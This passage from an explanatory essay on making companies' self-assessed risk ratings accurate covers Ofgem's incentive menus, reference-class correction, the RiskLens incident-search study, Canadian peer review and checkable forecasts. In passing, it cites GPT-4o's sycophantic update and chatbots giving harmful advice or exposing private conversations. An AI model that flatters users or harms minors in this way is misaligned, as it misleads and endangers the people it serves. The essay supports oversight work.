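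In the 2014 settlement for electricity distribution, all five company groups that went through the menu submitted forecasts above Ofgem's estimate, by between 3.8% and 13.4%. The gap doesn't prove that they exaggerated, because Ofgem had based its estimate on the more efficient companies and then cut it further. In 2018, Ofgem found that forecasts had been systematically higher than the companies' expected costs, by about a fifth in the worst cases. That gives more reason to suspect exaggeration, though Ofgem accepted that some of the difference could reflect real savings. Nobody ran the same price control without the menu, so the forecasts might have been even higher without it.

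Ofgem also changed the menu after the companies had submitted their plans. After it cut its cost estimate further, no group would have earned a reward, so it moved the break-even point to forecasts 2.9% above the estimate. This cost consumers about £290 million. British Gas, an energy supplier, argued in its appeal that the change could not improve plans that companies had already written and would lead them to expect leniency next time. Ofgem replied that companies would have less reason to submit good forecasts if it removed every reward. Both arguments are plausible, which is why a regulator should settle the terms before anyone submits a rating.

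Ofgem has since turned to other tools. Its *RIIO-ED2 Sector Methodology Decision* (2020) covers a Confidence Dependent Incentive Rate and a separate incentive for good business plans. Its *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) still has a chapter on "truth telling". In December 2025, Ofgem set companies' share of underspends and overspends at 39% for gas transmission and 50% for gas distribution, according to the consultancy Oxera (2025).

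In the 2018 review, Ofgem considered weakening the incentive where it couldn't check a forecast independently. If it could check 60% of a company's costs, and the company normally kept half of any saving, the company would instead keep 30%. A similar rule would make sense for AI. A regulator could attach financial incentives to predictions it can verify, such as an error rate, and leave out speculative ones.

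### A simpler menu for AI developers

A regulator often needs to know only whether a company thinks its risk is above some threshold. It could learn this by letting the company choose between two sets of terms. In this invented example, the safeguards cost €50,000:

| Choice | Cost before launch | Payment if an incident occurs |
|---|---|---|
| High rating | €50,000 | €100,000 |
| Low rating | Nothing | €1.1 million |

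The low rating saves €50,000 but adds €1 million to the cost of an incident, so it is cheaper only for a company that believes the chance of an incident is below 5%. A company that puts the chance at 10% would expect to pay €60,000 with the high rating and €110,000 with the low one. If the safeguards also make an incident less likely, the high rating becomes even more attractive.

The largest payment is about one fifteenth of the €16.2 million in the scoring-rule example, because the regulator isn't asking for an exact probability. Some start-ups still couldn't afford it, but they could buy insurance, which would give the insurer its own reason to examine the risk. For a threshold of one in 10,000, though, the gap between the two payments would have to be €500 million, so a menu like this can't replace direct safety requirements for catastrophic risks.

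### Correcting for past errors

Sincere optimists need a different kind of help, such as adjusting a new estimate using the record of similar projects, known as a reference class. Rail projects in Flyvbjerg's sample cost 45% more than estimated on average, so a planner with a €100 million estimate for a new line would budget €145 million. The planner can do this without knowing what will go wrong. The adjustment also corrects for governments choosing the projects with the lowest estimates, because the record contains only projects that went ahead.

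The same approach could correct probabilities. If a company's stated probabilities for its last 200 products add up to four expected incidents and eight occur, a simple correction would double its next estimate. But with only eight incidents, the right multiplier could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.9.

Assessors of AI systems would struggle to find a suitable reference class. Incident databases don't list systems that caused no harm, and a new kind of product may have few similar products to compare it with. If an assessor finds 20 similar systems and none has had an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. A broader class would provide more data, but the systems in it would be less alike.

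Adjustment also relies on raters not reacting to it. A company that knows the regulator will double its estimate can halve the figure first. A multiplier can't supply information that the estimates lack, which seemed to be the problem with low-capital banks' estimates. A regulator should therefore base corrections on past outcomes and also check for strategic behaviour.

### Showing raters past incidents

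A developer may also overlook a danger because it has never heard of a similar failure. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that searches 2,034 recorded incidents for those most relevant to a new product. The tool compares the product with each incident on their written descriptions and on eight features, such as the technology, the setting and the intended users. It then shows the five best matches. A language model describes how something similar could happen with the new product, rates the likelihood and severity, and suggests precautions.

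For a digital wallet that stores receipts, the tool found an incident in which Character.AI users could see other people's private conversations. The wallet and the companion chatbot both hold sensitive data that a fault could expose, though they have little else in common. A simpler search based only on written descriptions instead returned a dispute over the images Adobe used to train an image generator.

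Tang and colleagues tested RiskLens with 21 students and researchers who had experience with AI. Each participant chose a product, drew a plan for assessing its risks, used the tool and then revised the plan. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, rigour and confidence. One participant said that "at first my judgment was just like a gut feeling", but that the incident descriptions let them justify a rating.

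These results are weak evidence that the tool makes ratings more accurate. The study had no control group, and people may prefer a second draft because they have spent more time on it. Nobody independently graded the plans or compared them with later incidents, so it is unclear whether the ratings improved along with people's confidence.

The study's other figures measure how relevant the search results were. GPT-4o chose RiskLens's suggestions over those of the simpler search in 86.2% of 246 comparisons. After the researchers added 13 features that participants had suggested, such as vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, the figure was 91.4%. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so the comparisons partly measured how well the tool had learned to match those scores. But GPT-4o agreed with a human rater on 86% of a sample of 50 comparisons.

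Still, the design fits an experiment in which Buehler and colleagues removed students' average bias by having them connect past experience to the new task. RiskLens's scenarios make a similar connection, but a language model writes the first draft. The effect may be weaker if users only read that draft than if they had to write their own scenarios.

The tool could also push ratings too high. It shows five failures and none of the products that ran without trouble, so a user learns what can go wrong but not how often. Its incidents come from a database of publicised events, so it may direct attention towards harms that make headlines. Ideally, it would also give developers an estimate of how common such incidents are.

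### Independent review of the rating

Someone with no stake in the project may notice what the developer has missed. The Government of Canada requires peer review for systems rated Level II or higher. Under its guide, reviewers should start by checking the department's answers against the available evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them.

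Reviewers should receive a description of where people intervene in decisions, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review. That should be enough time to follow a few cases through the software, and a reviewer who did so could have caught the flaw in ArriveCAN's human check.

However, the department selects its own reviewers and may pay them. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends choosing experts from outside the department. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. These precautions help, but a reviewer who wants more work still has a reason to please the department, as the auditors in Gujarat had with the companies that hired them. The Treasury Board could assign reviewers at random from a list of qualified experts and pay them from a common fund. It can already specify an advisory board to carry out reviews.

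A more serious gap is that Level I systems don't need a review, so a department that wrongly rates its system Level I also avoids the check that might have exposed the error. The employment insurance model, which was one answer short of Level II, warranted a review. Reviewing a random sample of Level I systems would close much of this gap at a modest cost. If one in ten Level I ratings were too low, reviewers who could recognise the errors would have a 96% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30.

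### Predictions that someone can check

All of these remedies work better when a rating makes a checkable prediction that specifies the event, the people or uses it covers, the period, the expected frequency and who will measure it. Instead of rating the risk of inappropriate content "medium", Snap could have predicted that, in the three months after launch, My AI would give harmful advice in no more than one in 1,000 conversations with users under 18, as judged by independent reviewers using published criteria.

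A random sample of 10,000 conversations would be a reasonable test. If the true rate is one in 1,000, reviewers should find about ten cases, and usually between 4 and 17. Finding 40 would show that Snap had been too optimistic. The reviewers would need access to private conversations, so Snap would have to remove identifying details or let them work inside its own systems.

Companies will probably resist making such forecasts, because a wrong one could become evidence in a lawsuit. A regulator could reduce this fear by treating an honest but wrong forecast as a reason to revise the rating, and penalizing only companies that hide data or ignore the result. It could also keep some forecasts confidential until the test is over, but the public should eventually see both the forecast and the outcome so that people outside the regulator can learn which companies forecast well.

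### Re-rating after a change

Even an accurate rating can go out of date, because systems such as ArriveCAN and GPT-4o change after their assessments. A rule that requires a new rating only when the company considers a change significant would probably not have led to one for GPT-4o's sycophantic update, which OpenAI had expected to be minor.

Automatic triggers for new ratings would leave less room for such mistakes. A regulator could require a new rating when a company replaces the underlying model, opens the system to children, lets it take actions without approval or doubles its number of users. A serious incident should also trigger one. Each rating could also expire after a year, which would catch gradual changes that never set off a trigger. The company would have to record which version of the system each rating covers to make later comparisons possible.

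A full assessment after every update would be impractical for a chatbot that changes every few weeks. The company could instead repeat a fixed set of tests each time and reassess the system only if the results changed by more than an agreed amount. But such tests detect only the problems they measure, as OpenAI found with sycophancy, so the company would also have to consider comments from expert testers and a sample of real conversations when deciding whether to reassess.

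Researchers have tested few of these measures on AI. The RiskLens study and Schnitzer and colleagues' trial of a classification tool did so, but neither measured whether the final ratings were accurate. Canada uses peer review, but no published study appears to have compared ratings or incidents with and without it. Scoring rules, menus and random rechecks also appear to be untested on AI self-ratings.

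Canada's Treasury Board could test, at little cost, whether the threat of a recheck makes self-ratings more accurate. It could tell a random half of departments that it will recheck one in five of their assessments, including those at Level I, and not warn the other half. Independent reviewers would later rate a sample of systems from both groups without knowing which group each system came from. If the warned departments' ratings were closer to the reviewers', the threat would have worked on self-raters, as it did on paid auditors.
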